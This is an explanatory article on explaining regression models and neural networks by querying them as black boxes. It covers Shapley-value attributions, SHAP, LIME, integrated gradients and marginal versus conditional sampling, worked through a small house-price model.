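# Explaining regression models and neural networks by querying them as black boxes

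## Black-box models, queries and attributions

Query-based explanation accounts for the predictions of a trained machine-learning model without looking inside it. A program feeds the model altered versions of an input and uses the changes in the output to work out how much each part of the input contributed to the original prediction. The approach is part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. Developers use it to look for faults that don't show up in test scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relies on the ID will do well on test cases from the same data but badly in a hospital. The fault is hard to spot in the raw data or the predictions, but it becomes obvious when an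 explanation lists the ID among the reasons for a diagnosis.

The methods treat a model as a function that takes a list of values and returns a number. A linear regression multiplies each value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone who has the coefficients can follow the calculation. A neural network passes the values through many layers of multiplications and non-linear transformations. *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, too many for a person to trace. Both models are predictors in the sense of *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018). Training searches for parameter values that make the errors small, and the result is a function from input features to an output. Classifiers are also predictors in this sense, and *Local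 Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the score of one class as the number to explain.

Treating a model as a black box means using only the outputs it returns for inputs. Sometimes there is no alternative. Weld and Bansal mention a commercial image-recognition service whose customers can send it pictures but cannot inspect the model behind it. A network whose parameters are all available, or even a linear regression, also counts as a black box if the explanation does not use the parameters. A query consists of one input sent to the model and the output it returns.

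Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, without changing it. Model-agnostic methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any type of model. Many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, but some are not. For example, finding the pictures that most activate a given neuron works only on neural networks. Molnar describes four steps that model-agnostic methods share: sampling from the data, intervening on the sample, getting the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregating the results. Permutation feature importance, a simple case, shuffles one column of a data table and measures how much the model's error grows.

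Shuffling a column shows something about the model's behaviour across a whole data set, but it doesn't explain a single prediction. The difference is hardly noticeable for a linear model, because one set of coefficients describes every prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, point out that a complex model has no such short summary, but that its behaviour on one particular input is easier to describe. Weld and Bansal compare this to a doctor who explains one diagnosis without trying to teach all of medicine. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters a great deal across the data may matter little for a particular prediction, and vice versa.

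Explaining one prediction by queries usually produces an attribution, a list of numbers giving each feature's share in that prediction. A feature here is whatever unit the explanation scores. In a table it is normally a column. In a photograph it may be a patch of similar pixels, because scores for single pixels would mean little to a person, even though the network works on pixels. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from explanation in general, which also includes worked examples, rules and statements of what would have changed the outcome. They also distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they define as a property of the model itself.

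### The person's question and the program's queries

The answer to "why this price?" depends on what the price is being compared with, which the person asking seldom says. Psychologists find that people's explanations are contrastive, and Weld and Bansal illustrate this with a classifier that labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Pointing to the blue colour is a good answer for someone who expected a chickadee, but it is useless to someone who wonders why the classifier did not report denim trousers and needs to hear about the wings and the beak.

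Query-based methods compare the explained input with a reference, which is another input or a set of inputs. The reference might be an average case, a typical case or one particular rival. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference consciously, rather than treat it as a technical detail of the software, because the choice determines which contrastive question the explanation answers. A feature can push a prediction up relative to one reference and down relative to another.

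The person asks one question, in ordinary language, about one prediction. To answer it, the program sends the model many queries, most of them about inputs that don't interest the person. For example, it might query the price of a flat of the same size but thirty years old and far from a station. The program then condenses the outputs into an attribution. If the person asks a follow-up question, such as why the model did not predict some other outcome, the program runs more queries to answer it.

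### The house-price model

A small model shows the procedure in full. It predicts the price of a flat, in thousands, from its area in square metres, its age in years, and a station feature that equals 1 if there is a railway station nearby and 0 if there is not:

price = 100 + 3·area − age + 40·station + 0.5·area·station

This is a regression with one product term at the end, so a nearby station adds more value to a large flat than to a small one. Readers can use the formula to check the numbers by hand, but the program that explains the model does not need it.

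The flat has an area of 80 square metres, is 10 years old and has a station nearby, and the model prices it at 410. The reference flat has an area of 60 square metres, is 30 years old and has no station nearby, and the model prices it at 250. The person wants to know why the price is 410 rather than 250, so an attribution has to account for the difference of 160.

To find which features produce the gap, the program prices mixtures of the two flats. A coalition is a set of features that keep the explained flat's values while the program treats the others as absent. Here an absent feature takes the reference flat's value, which is the simplest of several possible meanings of "absent". The value function, v, gives the model's output for each coalition. With three features there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 coalitions, so eight queries determine v completely.

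| Features at the flat's values | Area | Age | Station | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the reference) | 60 | 30 | 0 | 250 |
| area | 80 | 30 | 0 | 310 |
| age | 60 | 10 | 0 | 270 |
| station | 60 | 30 | 1 | 320 |
| area, age | 80 | 10 | 0 | 330 |
| area, station | 80 | 30 | 1 | 390 |
| age, station | 60 | 10 | 1 | 340 |
| all (the flat) | 80 | 10 | 1 | 410 |

Every row except the last depends on the choice of reference. If the person had chosen a reference flat that was also near a station, switching the station feature between the two flats would change nothing, so the station would have no share in the gap, however much being near a station generally raises the model's prediction.

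### Removing one feature at a time

The obvious way to get from the table to an attribution is to take the flat as it is, remove one feature, and see how far the price falls. If N is the set of all features, the score of feature i is

aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing only the area lowers the output from 410 to 340, so the area scores 410 − 340 = 70. Removing only the age gives 390, a score of 20, and removing only the station gives 330, a score of 80. The scores add up to 170, which is 10 more than the gap they should explain.

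The surplus comes from the product term. Going from 60 to 80 square metres adds 60 to the price of a flat without a station and 70 to the price of a flat with one. The extra 10 exists only when the flat has both the larger area and the station. Removing either feature removes it, so one-at-a-time removal counts the same 10 twice, once for each feature. This is an interaction, an effect that features have jointly and that is not the sum of their separate effects. Age does not interact with the other features, so its score is 20 whichever way one computes it.

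The program could also start from the reference and add one feature at a time. Area then scores 310 − 250 = 60, age 20 and station 70, which makes 150. This time the sum is 10 less than the gap, because no single addition brings the larger area and the station together. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat the two procedures as mirror images and observe that both neglect interactions, since each looks at a feature's effect in only one setting. The flat would lose 70 in price if it shrank to the reference's size, and the reference would gain 60 if it grew to the flat's. Both figures are correct answers to what-if questions, but the person asked for the area's share of the gap. If the model had no product term, both procedures would give 60, 20 and 40, and the gap would be 120, exactly their sum.

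The flaw that produced an error of 10 in 160 can also leave no explanation at all. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. If the first value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, because the second suffices. The same holds if only the second is hidden, so removing one value at a time gives both a score of zero. But if both are hidden, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of a true result is only three quarters. Together the two values raise that chance to certainty, so their scores should not both be zero. Redundancy like this is common in real data, where two columns often carry much the same information.

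The method's advantage is that it needs few queries. With d features it needs d + 1, one for the full input and one for each removal, whereas the complete table needs 2ᵈ, which is over a million for twenty features. Covert and colleagues list several methods in current use that work this way, including occlusion, which blanks out one part of an image at a time.

### From tree extraction to SHAP

The idea of learning about a model by querying it predates the current interest in explainable AI. In the early 1990s, researchers who wanted to extract readable rules from a neural network mostly searched through the possible rules. Craven and Shavlik (1994) instead treated the task as a learning problem in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, because a program can query a network efficiently. Their next algorithm, TREPAN, presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured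 Representations of Trained Networks*, grew a decision tree to imitate the network, using the network as an oracle that supplies the label for any input.

A decision tree splits its examples at every branch, so a tree that learns from a fixed data set has few examples left near the bottom and chooses its last splits poorly. TREPAN avoided this by generating as many new inputs as it needed and using the network as an oracle to label them. Each input met the conditions that led to a given branch, and TREPAN drew the remaining values at random from each feature's distribution in the training data. It considered at least 1,000 examples before each split. On four data sets, with trees of at most 15 internal nodes, the tree and the network agreed on between 85.7 and 95.9 per cent of test cases, and the trees were more accurate than those that two conventional algorithms had learned directly from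 the data. Craven and Shavlik call these close approximations. That seems generous at the lower end, where the tree disagreed with the network on one case in seven and was therefore a different classifier from the one it was meant to explain.

A simple model like this, fitted to a black box's outputs so that people can read it instead, is called a surrogate. TREPAN placed no requirements on the network's architecture or training, and Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) described the algorithm as applicable to any other learned model too. However, TREPAN described the model as a whole and was not designed to show how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction.

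General methods for explaining single predictions came later. Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of two, both from 2008. Both changed one feature at a time, so they would miss the importance of the inputs in "1 OR 1", where changing either input alone leaves the result unchanged. In 2009, Štrumbelj and colleagues addressed this by examining every subset of features, but they retrained the classifier for each subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper avoided retraining and used sampling instead of working through every case. It also proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be added.

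In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which works for any classifier or regressor. It returned to surrogates but fitted them only to the neighbourhood of one input. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other existing methods all express a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature. They showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they considered desirable for those numbers, and they named their framework SHAP. The six methods included the sampling procedure of Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

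Covert and colleagues later extended the comparison to 26 methods and found that three choices specify each of them: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the effect of the removals. For the flat, the first choice was to substitute the reference's values, the second was to examine the predicted price, and the third was to subtract one feature at a time. The third choice is why the shares add up to 170 instead of the desired 160. A different summary of the same eight prices can make them add up to 160.

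## Why one procedure serves both regression models and neural networks

The program that priced the eight mixtures of the two flats needed an input whose parts it could change separately, an output it could read as a number, and values to put in place of absent features. Those values can come from any suitable list of flats. The program did not use the formula, weights, gradients (how fast the output changes with each input value) or any record of the training. Sarpong and Commey therefore set no conditions on the structure of the function they explain, which may be a deep network, a collection of decision trees or anything else that turns an input into a number.

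A neural network can therefore replace the formula without any change to the procedure. The only part of the house-price model that is not a plain sum is the product of area and station, and a single artificial neuron can reproduce it. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The following small network uses one:

price = 100 + 3·area − age + 40·station + 0.5·ReLU(area − 1000·(1 − station))

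The neuron outputs the area if a station is nearby. Otherwise its input is the area minus 1,000, which is negative for any flat smaller than 1,000 square metres, so it outputs 0. The network and the regression formula therefore give the same price for all such flats. The eight queries return the same eight prices from both models, so any method of computing an attribution from those prices gives the same result for both.

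### Equal functions, equal attributions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, named this property implementation invariance. It means that if two networks give equal outputs for all inputs, their attributions should be identical. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, and that this idea doesn't refer to how the network calculates the output. The property also matters in practice because a network often has more parameters than its function requires, so two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function. If the explanation differed between the two runs, the difference would reflect an accident of training.

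Methods that rely only on queries have this property automatically, apart from random variation if they choose their queries at random. Methods that work through a model's internals can lack it. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks' inner parts differ when x₁ is below 1, but both networks then output 0, so their outputs always agree. DeepLIFT is a method that passes the change in the output back through the network layer by layer. For the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a reference with both values at 0, it gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Queries cannot distinguish the networks, which both return 0 for the reference, 2 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₂ present and 1 with both.

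Decision trees have the same problem under the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm that calculates Shapley values from the structure of the trees. When this version reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results in proportion to the training examples that went each way. Those proportions depend on the splits higher up, so rearranging the splits can change the explanation without changing any prediction. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute the same function but for which the algorithm ranks the features differently. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs a pair in which a feature's score changes sign. This matters to lenders in the United States, who must tell rejected applicants the main factors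 behind the decision, because the reasons an applicant receives should not depend on the order of a tree's splits.

Because of this invariance, an attribution cannot show whether a predicted price came from a product term or a neuron. A developer who wants to repair a faulty network therefore learns which inputs matter but not which part to repair. The attributions are guaranteed to match only if the two models give the same output for every input the program queries, including artificial mixtures. Two models that predict the same price for every flat ever sold can predict different prices for a mixture that nobody has ever built, and their attributions can then differ.

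### The linear case

For a linear regression, a short calculation gives the attribution exactly. Let the model be f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and let μᵢ be the mean of feature i in a data set. Instead of using a single reference flat, the program now fills in the absent features from each row of the data set in turn and averages the outputs. Because the model is linear, the result is the same as filling in the means:

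v(S) = β₀ + (sum of βᵢxᵢ over features in S) + (sum of βᵢμᵢ over features not in S)

Adding feature i to the coalition S replaces βᵢμᵢ with βᵢxᵢ and leaves everything else alone:

v(S with i) − v(S) = βᵢxᵢ − βᵢμᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The right-hand side does not contain S, so the feature adds the same amount whichever others are present. Removing one feature at a time, adding one at a time and averaging over all orders therefore agree:

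aᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

These scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof for independent features, and Lundberg and Lee credit the result to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The formula also holds for correlated features if the program ignores the present values when it fills in absent ones, as it does here. It generally doesn't hold if the program uses only values that are likely given the present ones.

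Suppose the house-price model had no product term, the average flat had 70 square metres and was 25 years old, and half the flats were near a station. The model would predict a price of 370 for the flat, and its average prediction would be 305. Area would contribute 3 × (80 − 70) = 30, age −1 × (10 − 25) = 15 and the station 40 × (1 − 0.5) = 20, which add up to the difference of 65.

A regression coefficient gives the change in price per unit of a feature and is the same for every flat, while an attribution gives an amount of money for one flat compared with a reference. In the example, age has a negative coefficient but a positive attribution because the flat is newer than average. The station's coefficient is more than thirteen times that of area, yet its attribution is smaller. Coefficients also depend on the units. If the data recorded area in square feet, the area coefficient would fall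 from 3 to about 0.28, but the attribution would still be 30. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note the same invariance for a related measure of a variable's importance across a data set.

Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value implicitly compares every feature with zero, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls this product a natural choice for explaining one prediction, and it seems simpler, but it compares the flat with a new building of no area. The result also depends on arbitrary coding. If a column recorded the absence of a station as 1 and its presence as 0, the model could make identical predictions with a coefficient of −40, but the station's product would drop from 40 to 0. Subtracting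 the mean from the feature's value first removes the discrepancy, since −40 × (0 − 0.5) is 20, the same as with the original coding.

### From additive models to interactions

The derivation never needed straight lines. It needed each feature to contribute its own separate term. A generalized additive model has the form β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), where each fᵢ may be any curve, or even a neural network with a single input. Repeating the calculation gives

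aᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean of fᵢ over the data

To find the mean, the program must average the curve's outputs, because their mean usually differs from the curve's output at the mean input. Suppose age entered the price as −0.05·age², and half the flats were 10 years old and half 50. The term would be −5 for a newer flat and −65 on average, so age would get a share of 60. Using the output at the average age of 30, which is −45, would give a share of only 40.

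Some classifiers are additive too. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent pieces of evidence and adds up one contribution per feature on a logarithmic scale. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that for two classes and a suitable reference distribution, these contributions differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every person in the data.

Neural networks are generally not additive. In the house-price model, the product term makes v(S with i) − v(S) depend on S, so different summaries of this difference can give different numbers. The share of area also depends on the station, so two flats of 80 square metres can get different shares for their area. When the area's share is plotted against area for many flats, the points lie on a straight line for a linear model and on a curve for an additive model, while an interaction scatters them.

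*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that a tree model's attributions can include interactions between features but a linear model's cannot, so two models fitted to the same data may predict about equally well and still disagree about which features matter. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because two models with similar accuracy can be different functions, and the attributions reflect a real difference between them.

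### Choosing the features

The procedure switches features on and off, so each type of model needs a way to turn a list of switches into a valid input. For a table, the program copies each column from either the explained row or the reference. For an image divided into patches, Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the patches that are switched off. For text, they switch individual words on and off, even if the classifier converts words into long lists of numbers.

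Even in a table, single columns may be the wrong units to switch. A table might store a flat's district in ten columns, with a 1 in the column for the right district and 0 in the others. Switching these columns separately would create flats in two districts or in none. Treating all ten as one feature avoids this and reduces the number of coalitions.

The units also limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can identify it as the cause. A program could treat tone as a feature and replace it with normal colour, but only if someone thought of tone beforehand.

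### Choosing the output and its scale

In a regression, the number to explain is usually the predicted quantity. A classifier with many classes can return a score for each class, and Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that, under the Shapley conditions, the attribution for one output cannot depend on the other outputs. A program can still answer a question about two classes, such as why the model labels a bird a bunting and not a chickadee, by explaining the difference between their scores. If the model returns only a label, the program can count the label in question as 1 and any other as 0.

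The same output can also appear on different scales. Classifiers often calculate log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert them into a probability p. For example, a model's log-odds might be 6a + 2b, where a and b are both 0 in the reference and 1 in the explained input. Four queries cover every combination of these values. The table shows the outputs on four scales and the resulting Shapley shares, which average each feature's effect over the two orders in which a and b can be added.

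| Output explained | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 75% | 25% |
| Probability | 0.5000 | 0.9975 | 0.8808 | 0.9997 | 62% | 38% |
| "Yes" if probability is at least 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| "Yes" if probability is at least 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

On the log-odds scale the model is additive, so a gets 6 of the 8 units. On the probability scale, b adds 0.381 if it comes first but only 0.002 after a, because the probability is already close to 1. Averaged over the two orders, b gets 0.191 and a gets 0.308. Converting log-odds to probabilities therefore creates an interaction between a and b that is absent on the log-odds scale. Applying a cutoff changes the shares again. With a cutoff of 0.9, b is irrelevant, but with a cutoff of 0.8, it gets the same share as a.

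Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that for such models with two independent features, both the most important feature and the signs of the shares can change with the scale. If both features are at their means and the typical log-odds are positive, the shares are zero for the log-odds but positive for the probability. Fixing a feature at its mean leaves the expected log-odds unchanged but reduces their spread. When the probability is typically high, it can fall further than it can rise, so reducing the spread raises the expected probability.

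A cutoff also makes exact calculation harder. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that if each feature has a short list of possible values, a program with access to an additive regression model can compute exact Shapley values efficiently. If the model returns only whether the sum reaches a threshold, computing them becomes as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. The effect of each feature then depends on how close the others bring the sum to the threshold.

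The right scale depends on the question. A bank that estimates its losses needs probabilities, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know about the decision. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also finds that the ranking of features changes with the scale, and notes that probabilities are often easier to communicate. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) prefers log-odds for models whose probabilities crowd near 0 or 1, where real differences almost vanish. Switching to log-odds requires no extra queries, because the program can convert the probabilities it already has. But log-odds can also magnify unimportant differences. In the example, going from 0.9975 to 0.9997 counts for about as much as going from 0.5 to 0.88.

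When the program averages over several references, the result depends not only on the scale but also on whether the program averages before or after converting to that scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05.

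### What access to the internals buys

A developer who has the network can compute its gradient, which gives the rates of change for all features at once. Estimating the gradient by queries would take one query per feature plus one for the unchanged input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe gradients as the natural counterpart of regression coefficients, but a gradient covers only tiny changes. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit for the rise. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. The resulting scores add up to the change in the output.

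Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations were usually enough. By comparison, adding the features of a 100 × 100 image one at a time takes 10,000 queries for a single order if every pixel is a feature, or about 50 if the image is divided into 50 patches. A Shapley estimate needs several orders.

Gradients also require a function that changes smoothly enough. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Features that take only the values 0 and 1 cause a subtler problem. Integrated gradients divide the gap of 160 into 65 for area, 20 for age and 75 for the station when applied to the house-price formula, but into 60.8, 20 and 79.2 when applied to the small network. The results differ because the straight line between the two flats passes through values such as half a station, where the two models differ even though they agree on every possible flat. The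 eight queries use only the values 0 and 1, where the models agree.

Access also doesn't settle how to divide the credit. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to meet certain conditions, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and offers new proofs under other conditions.

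Internal methods can also hide the choice of reference. Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, divides a prediction among the inputs by passing their contributions forward through the weights. This takes a single pass and always gives the same result. For a house that the network priced at 29.06 thousand dollars, the number of rooms received 71.67 thousand, more than twice the price. The share of residents whom the data set classes as "lower status" received −8.56 thousand, whereas SHAP gave it +2.14 thousand. Oh's method starts from zero, while SHAP starts from the average prediction of 23.18 thousand. A low share of such residents can raise the price relative to an average house and still lower it relative to a house with a value of zero for that feature.

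Access to a model's internals helps most with trees. A program can explain each tree separately and add up the results, and each tree can use only the features it splits on. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, but a tree that uses ten of them has only 1,024. The interventional version of TreeSHAP uses the tree structure further to compute exact Shapley values for a given set of references, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of references. Unlike the path-dependent version, it estimates a quantity that depends only on the function, so it keeps implementation invariance.

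Chen and colleagues used this algorithm to calculate the correct values against which they measured the errors of query-based estimates. Those estimates vary from run to run because they are based on a sample of coalitions, and reducing the variation takes more queries. They describe the computation this requires as sometimes prohibitive. Internal methods have less of an advantage for deep networks, because fast ones such as DeepLIFT generally give biased estimates of Shapley values, while a sampling method can get as close as its number of queries allows. Even for trees, the exact calculation gives the right shares only for one particular meaning of "absent".

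## What it means to remove a feature

The house-price formula cannot price a flat of unknown age because, like most trained models, it needs a value for every feature. A program that treats age as absent still has to put some number in its place. The rule for choosing that number defines the value function, and Sarpong and Commey say it is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Covert and colleagues found that some well-known methods differ only in this rule. SHAP, two practical versions of it and the sampling procedure of Štrumbelj and Kononenko all explain a single prediction and summarise the effects with Shapley values, but they fill in absent features differently.

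### Three value functions

Let x be the explained input, S a coalition, and R the absent features. The rule behind the eight prices for mixtures of the two flats takes the absent values from a fixed reference r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_R)

Here x_S means the explained input's values for the features in S, and r_R means the reference's values for the others. Each coalition takes one query.

Marginal sampling, which the linear case already used, fills the gaps from each row of a data set in turn, whatever values the present features have, and averages the outputs:

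v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

X stands for a random row and E for the average over rows. With 100 rows, evaluating each coalition takes 100 queries. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) notes that the resulting Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values computed with each row as a fixed reference.

Conditional sampling fills in only values that are consistent with the present ones:

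v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The bar means "given that". If S contains only the station, the program averages the predictions for flats that really are near a station.

The three rules can disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose half the flats in a city are near a station. These flats have an average size of 50 square metres and an average age of 40 years, while the rest average 90 square metres and 20 years. The table shows what the house-price model returns before and after the program uses the fact that the explained flat is near a station.

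| Value function | No feature present | Only the station present | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (60 m², 30 years, no station) | 250 | 320 | +70 |
| Marginal sampling | 312.5 | 355 | +42.5 |
| Conditional sampling | 312.5 | 275 | −37.5 |

The formula adds money for a nearby station whatever the flat is like, and the first two rules reflect this. But flats near a station in this city tend to be small and old, so someone who knows only that a station is nearby should expect a lower price. Conditional sampling includes that inference in the station's effect.

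In marginal sampling, the absent features usually all come from the same row, so their values are consistent with one another even if they aren't consistent with the present features. Some methods draw each absent feature from a different row, which can change even the total to be explained. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product x₁·x₂, where both features are 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 if the two values come from the same row, but 0.25 if they come from separate rows.

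Marginal sampling is also called interventional or off-manifold sampling, and conditional sampling is also called observational or on-manifold sampling. The "manifold" is the region of realistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional value functions are equal only if the features are independent, which they rarely are.

### Filling gaps in images and text

Most programs that explain image classifiers use a fixed fill. They paint the absent patches black or grey, blur them, or extend the colours of neighbouring pixels into them. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring does not remove large, smooth objects such as mountains, so the model can still recognise them. A more elaborate method approximates conditional sampling by using a generative model to fill the patches with plausible content.

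Replacing removed pixels with a solid colour causes problems if that colour already carries information in the images. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels have the value zero. If the program also uses zero for removed pixels, removing a background pixel changes nothing, so it always gets a score of zero. But the empty space at the top of a 4 is what distinguishes it from a 9. Covert and colleagues found that most of the other fills they tried did highlight this space.

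Many text models accept inputs of any length, so a program can delete a word, although the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical. The program can also replace the word with a neutral one or a placeholder. Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible reference. A paraphrase keeps roughly the same meaning, so the attribution concerns the choice of words.

A developer who is still training the model can also blank out random features during training, so that the model learns to treat a blank as missing information instead of an ordinary value. This solves the problem for future models but doesn't help explain an existing one.

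### Two copies of one feature

A small example shows how marginal and conditional sampling disagree. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and their mean is zero. The input to be explained is (1, 1), for which the model returns 1.

| Features present | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
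| both | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only when x₂ is present alone. Marginal sampling then draws x₁ from the whole data set, where it averages zero. Conditional sampling draws it from rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in those rows.

Each feature's Shapley share is its average contribution over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can be added. Under marginal sampling, x₁ contributes 1 in both orders and x₂ contributes nothing, so the shares are 1 and 0. Under conditional sampling, whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each share is ½.

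The marginal answer correctly describes the function, because changing x₂ alone cannot change the output. But a person who knows only x₂ can predict the output perfectly, and the conditional answer correctly reflects that information.

The model g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ returns the same number as f on every input that can occur, so no test on real data can tell them apart. Marginal sampling gives g shares of 0 and 1, the reverse of f's, because it queries inputs such as (0, 1) on which the two models differ. Conditional sampling gives both models shares of ½ and ½. The dispute is mainly about whether an explanation should distinguish f from g.

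### The case for marginal sampling

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them with marginal sampling, which is justified if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal sampling is the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation by getting closer to the conditional average made it worse.

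The argument for marginal sampling rests on a distinction between the features of a real object and the numbers entered into the model. A real flat's size and age may be related in many ways, but a user can type any number into one input field without affecting the others. To find out what one field does to the output, the program should therefore set it to its value in the case being explained and let the other fields vary as they usually do, regardless of that value. This method, marginal sampling, requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world, because the only causal relation involved is between the model's inputs and its output.

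Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They took the correct share of feature i to be βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly what marginal sampling gives for any linear model. Marginal sampling came closer to these shares than conditional sampling did. The experiment shows how far conditional shares can be from this standard, but not that the standard is right.

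Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional sampling because it gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The training method set seven of the ten coefficients to zero, but all seven features still received non-zero shares under conditional sampling. With a fixed reference, their shares were zero. An auditor relying on conditional shares could therefore wrongly conclude that a lender's model uses a forbidden feature.

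They also show that a conditional share can move in the wrong direction. Suppose f = 100x + y and the data contain three equally common combinations of x and y: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output increases with y, but the conditional share of y falls from about +16.1 at (1, 0) to about −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so a low y is evidence of a high x, which adds much more to the output. Someone who used these shares to decide how to raise the output would lower y, and the output would fall.

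### The case for realistic inputs

The weakness of marginal sampling is that it can combine values that don't belong together. Suppose a table lists the area and number of rooms of each home. To explain the price of a flat of 25 square metres, the program may keep the area but take the number of rooms from a large house, and so query the model for the price of a flat of 25 square metres with six rooms. The model was trained to predict prices accurately for homes in the data, none of which were like this. A linear regression continues its straight lines, but a neural network may return almost anything. Its prediction is then little evidence of how it treats ordinary flats, but still counts towards the attribution like any other.

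Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They kept some pixels of a handwritten digit and filled in the others from randomly chosen digits, as marginal sampling does, and the results didn't look like digits. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, likewise warns that outputs for implausible combinations have little practical relevance. A developer can also build a model that responds differently to such artificial queries than to ordinary inputs, and the explanation then misrepresents how the model normally behaves.

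Frye and colleagues measured how often unrealistic queries lead to wrong explanations, using data for which they knew the correct explanation. They generated points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the point's hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent of points that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers without error. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest shares to the first five features. Explanations based on marginal sampling failed this test in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

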